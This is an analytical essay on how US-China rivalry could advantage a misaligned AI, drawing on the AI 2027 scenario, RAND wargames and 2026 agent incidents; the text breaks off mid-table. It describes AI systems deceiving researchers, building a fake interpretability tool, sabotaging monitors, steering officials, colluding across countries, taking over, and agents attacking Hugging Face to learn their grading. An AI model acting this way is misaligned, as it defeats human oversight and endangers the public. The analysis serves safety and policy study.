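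Fear of China also leads OpenBrain to put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity by September. The company considers this sensible because Agent-4 is better at hacking than any human and the danger of Chinese infiltration is extreme. Agent-4 does not have to create or even exaggerate the threat to get this role. Copies of Agent-3 still monitor Agent-4 by checking every line of code and reporting anything suspicious, but they are much less capable than it is. The staff who suspect Agent-4 therefore depend on computers that it protects.

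This is the scenario's best example of rivalry helping an AI that did nothing to cause the rivalry. The AI's advantage still depends on a choice that a more careful company could avoid. OpenBrain could have used an older model for its defence, or had Agent-4 look for weaknesses while people and other systems controlled the network. Either option might have left the company more exposed to China. How much more depends on how far the newest model is ahead of older ones, and the scenario makes that gap very large.

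Security against spies can also improve safety. The measures that keep Chinese agents out make it harder for anyone to copy Agent-4, and may make it harder for Agent-4 to escape. American intelligence agencies in the story worry mainly that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary in return for protection. Security damages oversight when it restricts who may know about the system, but a government could in principle give clearances to independent safety researchers as well as to soldiers.

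### Espionage in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, the players decide whether to spy, and the facilitators found that almost all teams did. When teams kept their research secret, hacking usually decided the result. A team with few researchers could invest in cyber power and steal what it had failed to develop, so a team with excellent researchers but poor defences also advanced its rivals' work.

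The facilitators also came to see cyber power as more destabilising than visible military power. This is likely because players can see a rival's army grow and respond to it, but learn of a rival's hacking ability only after an attack, if at all. A government that can't tell whether an intruder has already copied its best model has to plan for the possibility, so it may act as if it had no lead even when it has a large one.

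Theft did the most damage on the final turn, when one team was about to reach radically transformative AI alone and another could steal its work. This reopened the race and added another safety check that could fail. The thief also might not have the safety research that went with the technology.

Teams competed for researchers, data and computing power, which made these obvious targets for attempts to slow a rival. Disrupting the supply of computer chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and it made the world less stable. If a blockade delays a rival by a year but both sides lose the trust they need for an agreement, the extra year may not make anyone safer.

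None of this requires the AI to have goals, and in Intelligence Rising it has no moves for exploiting a theft. The game therefore supports a more modest claim than *AI 2027* does: espionage can increase the number of places where an unsafe system may appear and reduce the time anyone has for testing. The game does not test whether a system could also use the rivalry to its advantage.

### "Use it or lose it" in Cyber Surprise

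In RAND's Cyber Surprise, a Chinese AI system called LING MAO is closing off American access to Chinese networks. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, the system can analyse, write and repair computer code. The following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others hit Taiwan as a major typhoon approaches, threatening its communications and chip production.

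Across the six sessions, the players were very willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it was gone, and some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power and thought that preventing it could justify risking retaliation.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that LING MAO closes half of the remaining ways into Chinese networks every week. If the American government spends three weeks finding out what the system can do, it will have one eighth of its access left. If it acts at once, it will have all of its access but almost none of that information. Even an adviser who would normally wait out of caution may recommend an early attack, because waiting takes away the means of acting later.

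At first, LING MAO only repairs security holes in China's own networks. Any government would call that defence, and American agencies would do the same for their networks if they could. But it alarms the United States, which had come to rely on those holes. China would be alarmed in the same way if an American system began to shut Chinese spies out of American companies. Sabotage can become more attractive during the weeks when a rival can see better defences being built, even though those defences are supposed to make it less attractive in the long run.

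The players reached these views without reliable intelligence about LING MAO, or even about how far comparable American models had progressed, and the briefings did not identify who was behind the attacks. They repeatedly said that a government would need plans prepared in advance for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and working with allies. Their willingness to attack may partly reflect the lack of such plans, since a group with two hours and no prepared alternatives will tend to discuss the forceful options it already knows.

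The proposal to acquire LING MAO comes closest in the exercise to showing how rivalry might help an AI. One explanation for the attacks was that the system had escaped its operators' control. If that was true, an American agency that stole and ran the model would have put an uncontrolled AI on its own computers. Sabotage carries a similar risk, because attacking the people and computers that supervise a dangerous system could weaken the only control over it. The exercise ends before any of these plans takes effect, so it shows that experts can talk themselves into sabotage under pressure, but not whether an AI would benefit.

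The players were also all on the same side, so they never faced a Chinese team that could explain its intentions, make an offer or retaliate. Any of these might have changed their advice.

### Breakwater and the importance of time

Breakwater, the two-sided game that RAND introduced in April 2026, is about whether to attack a rival's "AI ecosystem", any part of which can be a target. A competitor may attack either to gain the lead or to stop the other side from reaching AGI first. RAND's greatest concern is that such an attack could start a war that escalates to catastrophe.

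RAND also wants to learn from Breakwater how competitors' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It had only recently begun playing the game when it published the overview, and it presents its conclusions as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater is so far more useful for defining these questions than for answering them.

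In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on how long they thought they had before China reached AGI, and that players who saw a large advantage in being first favoured more aggressive measures. This fits the reasoning in Cyber Surprise. A player who expects AGI in ten years has time to wait for better intelligence, try diplomacy and change course if it fails. If the player instead expects it in ten months and thinks the winner will keep the lead for good, there is time for only one decision, and sabotage may seem the less dangerous choice.

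If so, the two sides could frighten each other into an attack even if the technology did not change. A company that announces rapid progress to impress investors also makes its rival think less time is left. A misaligned AI advising a government could do the same by giving a forecast that is slightly too early. This last step is conjecture that Two Moonshots does not test, but it would be far easier for the AI than planning a war.

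A threat of sabotage meant to slow an AI project can also lead its developer to shorten safety testing. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer expects a 10 per cent chance of crippling sabotage each month. Its project would then have about a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of surviving a six-month test. The developer might decide to use its system straight away, perhaps to defend itself against the expected attack, though it could also improve its defences first.

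### Could the threat of sabotage stabilise the race?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of mutual sabotage could stabilise the race in a way that resembles nuclear deterrence. If each country can disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, and both know it, each will expect the other to strike before a project is finished, and so has less reason to race. On this view, the ability to sabotage prevents the races that help a misaligned AI, and a state could also use it to stop a rival's AI that was getting out of control.

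For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the project in time and be able to stop it. Let *G* be what a country gains from racing undisturbed, *C* what it loses if sabotage succeeds, and *p* the chance that the rival both notices and succeeds. Racing is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*, so it stops being worthwhile when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

The threat has to be more reliable when winning is worth more. If the gain and the loss are equal, *p* has to be above 0.5. A rival with a 70 per cent chance of noticing and, having noticed, a 70 per cent chance of success falls just short, with a *p* of 0.49. If a permanent lead is worth three times the loss, *p* has to be above 0.75, so the two chances, if equal, must each be about 87 per cent.

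The exercises give reasons to doubt both chances. Teams in Intelligence Rising can hide their research, and the players in Cyber Surprise felt they had little information. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks fail against a site that China has isolated. Sulmeyer (2026) reviews publicly known cyber operations in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* and concludes that they have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Sabotage may therefore become more effective, but defence may improve too, as LING MAO shows. Missiles would be more reliable against a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but they would also be much more likely to start a war.

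Even if sabotage works, it can leave both countries worse off. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In RAND's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The payoffs below are invented to show this structure, with the American payoff first.

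| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by sabotaging whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

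Defenders of deterrence can answer that countries face each other more than once. Suppose that the game continues to another round with probability *q*, and that either country will respond to one act of sabotage with sabotage in every later round. An attacker then gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in each later one. The expected loss is 2*q*/(1 − *q*), which is at least as large as the gain when *q* is one third or more. That threshold is fairly low, but the argument assumes that the victim can still retaliate in the next round. If a successful attack lets the attacker reach AGI first and keep a permanent lead, it can go on collecting 4, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter it. RAND finds that repeated play, the arrival of AGI "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make its version of the race more competitive.

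The games' results mostly support RAND's view. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked the leader, so the leader had either not expected an attack or had decided to race anyway. This is a fair objection to the idea that the danger of sabotage alone can keep a race calm. It applies less to a world in which both governments have announced what they will attack and built the means to detect it, because most of these games began without such an arrangement. The same limitation applies to *AI 2027*, in which the American government turns down China's approaches on arms control while it believes it can win. It might have listened if it had thought that China could reliably disable OpenBrain's data centres.

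A threat to attack any project that gets too close to AGI is hard to obey when nobody agrees on what "too close" means. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. She concludes that developing AGI faster could improve stability. But moving faster would also give developers less time to find out whether their systems are misaligned.

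Constant sabotage might have one advantage for people who worry mainly about misaligned AI, because it would slow every developer down. Whether that made the world safer would depend on what developers did with their systems in the meantime. A country under constant attack wants the best available defender for its networks, and in *AI 2027* that defender is Agent-4. It also wants data centres that an enemy can't switch off, but American officials in the story want an emergency shutdown system in case an AI goes rogue. Engineers could try to build a switch that only authorised people can use, but they would have to protect it from both foreign hackers and the AI, possibly while relying on the AI for advice about the hackers.

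## When governments cannot tell whether a rival or an AI attacked

A government that suffers a cyberattack has to work out who was responsible before it can choose a response. This process, called *attribution*, is slow because attackers work through other people's computers and can copy one another's tools. Until recently every suspect was human, whether a foreign state, a criminal gang or a terrorist group. An AI system that has escaped its developers' control would be another possible suspect, and it would have no territory to threaten and might have no demands to meet.

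A country attacked by a foreign state will want to put its forces on alert, conceal the damage and prepare to retaliate. But if the attacker is an AI spreading through the world's networks, the victim needs other countries to find and switch off the copies on their computers, so it has to tell them quickly what it knows. For the United States, China would be one of the most important of those countries, and probably also the first suspect.

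A misaligned AI could therefore gain a good deal from a wrong guess. If Washington blames Beijing for the AI's attack, the two governments best placed to shut the AI down may stop talking, and each may mistake the other's precautions for preparations for war. The AI only has to keep quiet, because two governments that already distrust each other will naturally suspect each other. A more cunning system might plant false evidence, but RAND's Robot Insurgency, the exercise that deals most directly with this problem, gives its AI agents no known motive and so covers only the simpler case.

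### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran four sessions of Robot Insurgency over two months in 2025. Players took the roles of principals on the National Security Council. Smith and colleagues invited officials from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, as well as former officials as senior as deputy secretary. The other players were analysts from RAND, universities and other think tanks.

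| Session | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Junior analysts made up three quarters of the third group, and the fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials. All four groups argued about who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, so whether players raise these questions doesn't seem to depend on rank or government experience. But everyone played the American side, and RAND made small changes to the story and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion.

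The first briefing describes an attack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and says American intelligence has reports of similar attacks around the world. It does not identify the attacker. The players must advise the president on military options against any state that may be involved and on whether to shut down digital systems.

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond assertively enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI could spread further.

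The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. A government can hardly rush forces towards Taiwan or the South China Sea while asking Beijing for close technical help. Cooperation would also require the United States to explain which of its systems the intruder had entered and how, and a hostile China could use that information in its next attack. Smaller steps would conflict less. A government could protect its own bases without moving ships towards China, or send Beijing samples of the malicious code without opening its networks, but these steps might not be enough against a fast-spreading AI.

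Fear of a second attack made the players more aggressive, even though their uncertainty made it hard to choose a target. In every session they wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said that not knowing would push them towards preventive action, even if the action itself caused disruption.

#### Measures that do not depend on the attacker

Smith and colleagues also report that the players looked for "no-regret" responses, steps that make sense whoever is responsible. The players chose to strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command and communications, isolate data centres that an intruder might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

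These measures suit an uncertain government because an infected data centre is dangerous whether the intruder works for China or is an AI acting on its own. However, the players doubted that the US government could carry them out. They did not know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the machines, and many of the robots may come from abroad. Some players thought that each machine would need a physical shutdown switch, since an intruder could disable one that existed only in software. The name "no-regret" is also somewhat inaccurate, because players expected their emergency measures to have serious economic and social side effects. They asked for estimates of these effects, but nobody could provide them.

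#### After the players learn that it was an AI

The second briefing, set one week later, identifies AI agents as the attackers. By now the agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate with anyone. In all four sessions, the players then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wished the US and Chinese governments had already set up a back channel for this kind of emergency, so that officials on both sides would already understand the danger and know one another. The United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026.

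The players who wanted China's help still asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. This remaining suspicion could help an AI even after everyone had correctly identified it as the attacker, because each government would hold back some of its best people and computers to guard against the other.

The players also wanted to attack the agents, with methods ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far. In one session, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If so, a message to Beijing might pass through equipment that the agents controlled, and neither side could be sure that it was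 reading what the other had written. At least some players in each session argued that only AI could defend against such attacks, and they wanted plans to keep developing AI during the emergency.

RAND had scripted the second briefing, so a group that wanted to mobilise against China received the same news as a group that wanted to wait. The group that wanted to mobilise never found out how a week of hostility would have affected its chances of getting China's help. The sessions therefore provide no evidence about how much harm a mistaken response would do, though they are good evidence that experienced people see a conflict between the two responses.

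### How sure a government would have to be

To see what the choice depends on, suppose that the United States can only mobilise against China or cooperate with it, and that the attacker is either China or a rogue AI. The table gives made-up numbers for the harm to the United States in each case, in arbitrary units.

| | China attacked | An AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
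| Cooperate with China | 60 | 30 |

Let *p* be the probability that China did it. The expected harm from mobilising is

20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 80*p*,

and the expected harm from cooperating is

60*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 30*p*.

Cooperating and mobilising are equally good when 70 = 110*p*, or *p* ≈ 0.64. Cooperating is better if *p* is lower, and mobilising is better if it is higher. With these numbers, a government that thinks China is slightly more likely than not to be guilty should still cooperate, because mistaking an AI for China does more harm than mistaking China for an AI.

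The break-even point depends only on the cost of each mistake. If *a* is the extra harm from cooperating with a guilty China, and *b* the extra harm from mobilising against an innocent one, mobilising is better when

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

In the table, *a* is 40 and *b* is 70. An official who believes that China, if guilty, is about to invade Taiwan might set *a* at 140, which lowers the break-even point to one third. Two advisers who use these different values of *a* could give opposite advice even if they agree that the chance of Chinese guilt is 50 per cent, and better forensic work might not settle their dispute.

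Evidence of China's guilt would raise *p*, and an AI might be able to fabricate some. Suppose investigators start with *p* at 0.5 and then find that the attack came through servers used by Chinese intelligence. If they consider this four times as likely when China is guilty as when an AI is, the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 and *p* rises to 0.8, above the break-even point of 0.64. If they allow for the possibility that a capable AI broke into those servers to mislead them, they might consider the clue only one and a half times as likely when China is guilty. Then *p* rises only to 0.6, and cooperation is still better.

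Investigators who allow for forged evidence are harder to fool, but they also give a guilty state an excuse. A government could launch an attack, make it look like the work of an escaped AI and then offer to help investigate. This story will become more believable as AI systems get better at hacking.

The same method can estimate the value of waiting. At *p* = 0.5, the better choice is to cooperate, with an expected harm of 45. A government that knew who had attacked would choose correctly in both cases, which would lower the expected harm by 20 units, to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25. If each day without a decision adds 4 units of harm, an investigation that is certain to identify the attacker is worth waiting up to five days for. If measures that do not depend on who attacked, such as hardening networks, reduce this to 2 units a day, it is worth waiting up to ten.

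China would also have to guess who was responsible. In Robot Insurgency the attacks are worldwide, so Beijing might have its own casualties and suspect Washington. American ships moving towards Taiwan would seem to confirm this suspicion. Even if the AI forged no evidence, each government could start below its own break-even point for mobilising and still mobilise, because the other's precautions had raised its estimate of the other's guilt.

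### When a state exploits the confusion

In RAND's Societal Warfare games, the rival is guilty, which makes them a useful corrective to the idea that governments should be slow to blame a rival. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll, Girven and colleagues, 2026) describes seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again advised the president as principals on the National Security Council.

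In this story, many Americans are angry about jobs lost to AI and worried about its safety. China runs a coordinated influence campaign that feeds this anger and worry, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The AI is the target in this conflict and has no plan of its own.

The players struggled to decide in time because they could not easily distinguish between protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack. A damaged data centre might be the work of Chinese agents, local people who had lost their jobs, or local people encouraged by Chinese propaganda. State and city officials might encounter the campaign first, without good communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems under attack. The players also concluded that the propaganda did not have to be convincing, since it reached people who already distrusted the government and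 AI companies.

Delay helps the attacker here too, but the mistake to avoid is the opposite of the one in Robot Insurgency. A government that has learned not to blame China hastily would give China more time for its campaign. No default suspect is safe in both scenarios, so faster investigation and defences that work against any attacker are more useful than a general rule about whom to suspect.

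Societal Warfare also implies that if a foreign power spreads fear about AI safety, officials may start to treat real warnings as foreign propaganda. An engineer who reports that a system is deceiving its developers might then struggle to get a hearing, because the warning would sound much like the campaign. This would help a misaligned AI, even though China intended to damage American AI companies. The games did not test this possibility, but it follows fairly directly from the players' difficulty in telling domestic grievances from foreign ones.

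Arnold and colleagues recommend faster attribution and information-sharing between agencies, clearer legal authority to respond, and joint attribution with allies. They also want the government to know more about what happens inside leading AI companies. This would help in either scenario, because a government that knows which AI systems are running and what they can do is more likely to recognise one of them in an attack.

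RAND's synthesis of 26 other games on loss of control also combines technical and political trouble. Besides Cyber Surprise, its scenarios are Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. RAND asked what institutions would need in a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". It sorted the answers into preparations to make beforehand, the most important decisions once such a crisis begins, and plans for getting through it.

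Attribution is harder than a purely technical account would suggest, because investigators might correctly identify an AI as the attacker and still fail to convince the public or foreign governments. The synthesis collects what players thought necessary, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a real government would identify the right attacker.

### How long identification took in 2026

By the time RAND published the Societal Warfare report, AI agents had broken into the networks of real organisations. None of these cases involved deaths or a confrontation between states, but they give some idea of how long it can take to discover that an AI is responsible.

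OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). That was a week after the attack ended, about as long as the interval between the two briefings in Robot Insurgency. For the last four days of that week, the public knew about the attack but not that an AI company's agents had probably carried it out.

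Explaining the agents' behaviour took longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. In an international crisis, knowing why the agents attacked could matter as much as knowing who was responsible, because a government would want to know whether the agents had finished or were about to attack again.

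Anthropic's case took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, which became public only in late September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. These gaps of about three months or more are between intrusion and public disclosure, and the companies or the victims may have identified the source sooner without saying so.

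In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argues that the Australian breach raised the prospect of hostile acts by AI systems with no political decision behind them. Alpert says this was the first time, but RAND's players had discussed the same prospect more than a year earlier. Still, a breach of a government's servers brings the problem closer to international politics. Australia is an American ally, and could accept that an American company had made a mistake. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American company's software during a period of intense rivalry, and might not have believed a statement that nobody had ordered it.

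The cases also suggest that attribution may depend heavily on the AI's developer. A victim sees strange activity on its network, but the developer has records of what its agents were doing. OpenAI could check those records and admit responsibility. A Chinese developer might first need its government's permission to do so, and American officials might not believe the admission. If the agents had copied themselves to other computers, as they do in Robot Insurgency, the developer's records might soon be out of date.

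These incidents also give some reason for hope. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what had happened despite commercial reasons to keep quiet. Investigators identified the agents in the Hugging Face case within days, even though nobody had much practice. With better records and an agreed way of reporting incidents, the next identification could be faster. But the companies' agents are also becoming more capable, and nobody knows whether investigators will improve as quickly.

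How much these incidents have to do with misalignment is debatable. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) compares them to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and objects to commentators who see them as a sign of bad intentions. The comparison is partly fair, because people had set the agents to work on hacking tests. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident, unlike a missile, chose a new target to find out how they would be graded. Their developer had not intended them to pursue that aim, which makes them misaligned in the sense used here. Nothing suggests that they understood the rivalry between states or tried to use it.

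### The Chinese ship

Biddle mainly discusses an incident from the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulating in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

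The report was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other public information and classified signals intelligence, then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the error.

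CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from, answered its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. One source said the false report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about how China would have reacted to a boarding, which nobody can check. Biddle goes further and treats the episode as one that could have led to human extinction. The reporting supports the narrower conclusion that American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report.

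Misalignment is not known to have played a part. Biddle stresses that the model was working under direct human supervision, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it had a goal of its own or tried to deceive anyone. Chatbots often make false statements that sound confident, and one of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that CNN presented the danger as people acting on false information from an AI, rather than an AI "going out of control".

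The incident is still relevant to false attribution because officials nearly used force against a rival that an AI had made look guilty. The false claim also became more persuasive as it was passed on. An analyst might doubt a chatbot's answer, but the second use of AI put that answer into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to trusting. Later readers could not easily see how weak the original evidence was.

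Rivalry with China contributed in a more ordinary way than rivalry does in the scenarios, by encouraging the use of an AI tool that then produced a false reason to confront China. The Pentagon has been spreading AI tools through a workforce of about three million, partly because officials fear falling behind China. Some intelligence officials told CNN that this was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and analysts and officials described various systems with no single set of rules.

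People caught the mistake, but very late, by going back to the intelligence behind the report. The same check might work less well against an AI trying to mislead them. If a chatbot misreads a manifest, anyone can find the error by reading the manifest. A misaligned system with access to the same files could make a false claim consistent with them, or alter them, and could wait until officials had no time to check.

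## How the AI gains power as adviser, arms builder and negotiator

An AI system that officials already trust has little need to forge evidence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI gains most of its power from permissions that people give it, and they give them more readily because they fear China.

### From suspect to adviser

After the oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's leaders order a few quick fixes, such as a change to the model's written rules and some retraining, because they want to keep their lead without looking careless. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals stay the same.

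When Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, it faces the same problem as its developers, which is how to make a more capable system share its goals, but it has far more labour. It runs as 300,000 copies, each working at 60 times human speed, so it can do about 1.5 million researcher-years of thinking in a month. OpenBrain has perhaps ten human alignment researchers with access to the project. Agent-4 doesn't try to sort out its own goals, which are a muddle of drives picked up in training. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about suspicious parts of the research, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them to understand.

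The older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so OpenBrain finds it hard to justify using those two as monitors and leaves most of the work to Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job. According to a note in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. To catch this, OpenBrain would have needed a monitor that could understand Agent-5 but that Agent-5 had not helped design. OpenBrain could probably have gotten one only by going back to simpler systems, as it does in the slowdown ending.

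In November 2027, Agent-5 tells the committee that with more autonomy it could deliver more efficient power plants and data centres, profitable products, lobbying in Washington, defence research and untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee wants to beat China and agrees at once. Agent-5 may now act in all these areas on the sole condition that a monitoring system stays in place, but it is already sabotaging that system.

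In the same month, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. DeepCent is now three months behind, and the General Secretary fears that American AI could bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. Accepting the offer would have been the simplest way to stop Agent-5, because it required no new technical evidence against the system. A month earlier, OpenBrain had refused to pause because its lead was too small, so its combined reasoning would rule out stopping at any lead.

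By December, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do so for hours a day because it quickly gives them good advice. Agent-5 learns nearly everything important in the government and begins to steer events by adjusting its advice and arranging favours between politicians. Some officials refuse to use it and lose out to rivals who do. Competition for office therefore spreads the system through the government, much as competition with China spread it through OpenBrain.

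Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that people could probably still have switched Agent-5 off at this point. Agent-5 therefore considers a coup too risky and mostly follows the rules. A few critics notice that it seems to play down arguments for actions that would harm its interests, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers earlier warnings about AI that did not come true. December 2027 is probably the last month in the story when people have a plausible chance of keeping control.

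### The arms build-up

By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It needs permission only for high-level decisions, and officials almost always grant it. But Agent-5 still depends on people for factories, robots and weapons.

American military leaders want to be sure that China can't surprise them. Agent-5 convinces them that China is using DeepCent's models to develop dangerous new drones and missiles, and perhaps the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons within a few months that could counter all of these. The generals dislike taking people out of military decisions but accept it under the circumstances. Agent-5 also proves to be the country's best strategist in every wargame, which is one argument for giving it a role in command.

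The Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing, so each country's response gives the other evidence for its fears. An American official who distrusted Agent-5 and checked satellite photographs would see Chinese arms factories going up, and might conclude that Agent-5 was right. Better intelligence about Chinese weapons would therefore not be enough to expose the AIs. The two governments would have to compare what their AIs were telling them, which is hard to imagine between countries preparing for war.

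To arm themselves against each other faster, both countries set up special economic zones, where the AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay and build factories, following detailed instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes to building more factories, and the rest makes weapons and consumer goods. The zones give the AIs an industrial base that needs fewer people every month.

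The speed of this build-up is one of the more doubtful parts of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the conversion of American industry during the Second World War and assume that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. They estimate that the zones' economy could double in about a year without outside trade, and point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't produce another car factory, or the mines and power stations that supply it. They describe their guess as very uncertain. If the build-up took twenty years instead of two, governments would have far more time to notice what the zones were for, and Agent-5 would depend on human workers throughout. Governments could also have kept people in charge of what the factories made, but they would then have armed more slowly than a rival that did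 not.

### The peace treaty

By 2029 both countries have enormous arsenals, and their leaders want to end the standoff without leaving themselves vulnerable to the other side. The AIs propose that each country replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that would help both America and China flourish. Under international monitoring, the Americans replace all the chips running Agent-5, and China does the same with its own system.

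The treaty is a real compromise between the two AIs, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, and Consensus-1 serves their goals. Since Agent-4 built Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, the American share of the bargain goes to Agent-4, which OpenBrain's safety staff had wanted to shut down two years earlier.

Inspectors can confirm that a country has removed its old chips and that both countries now run the same AI, but they can't confirm its goals, because only the two AIs that designed it are capable of understanding it. Those two AIs are secretly on the same side, so neither will expose a trick by the other, as enemies checking a shared design usually would. The second check therefore makes the governments more confident without giving them good reason to be. To stop the plan, they would need someone else who could examine Consensus-1, but by 2029 they have relied on their AIs for so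 long that nobody can.

The treaty also removes the last rival that might have had a reason to expose either AI. Consensus-1 spends several months curing diseases, ending poverty and providing a generous basic income. It delays its betrayal because success becomes more certain as it gains power, and most people see the delay as proof that it is safe.

### Why two misaligned AIs might prefer each other

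A note in *AI 2027* compares American officials' fear that a rogue AI will ally with a foreign enemy to the story of Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with its local rivals and returned to destroy it. Agent-5 makes its deal with China's AI, against both the American and Chinese governments, whereas the officials expect a rogue AI to ally with another government.

The two systems have different goals, and DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is the weaker of the two. Early in 2028 it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance, and they agree to support each other's interests against people. *AI 2027* gives few details of this first agreement. In the separate slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly admits its misalignment to the American AI and bargains over the resources of space, but the American AI is loyal and reports the conversation to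 the White House.

Gatlen's forum post *AI 2027 Response*, which is mostly critical of the deal, illustrates the incentive with numbers. Gatlen supposes that open conflict between the AIs would end as follows:

| Result | Open conflict | Bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | – |

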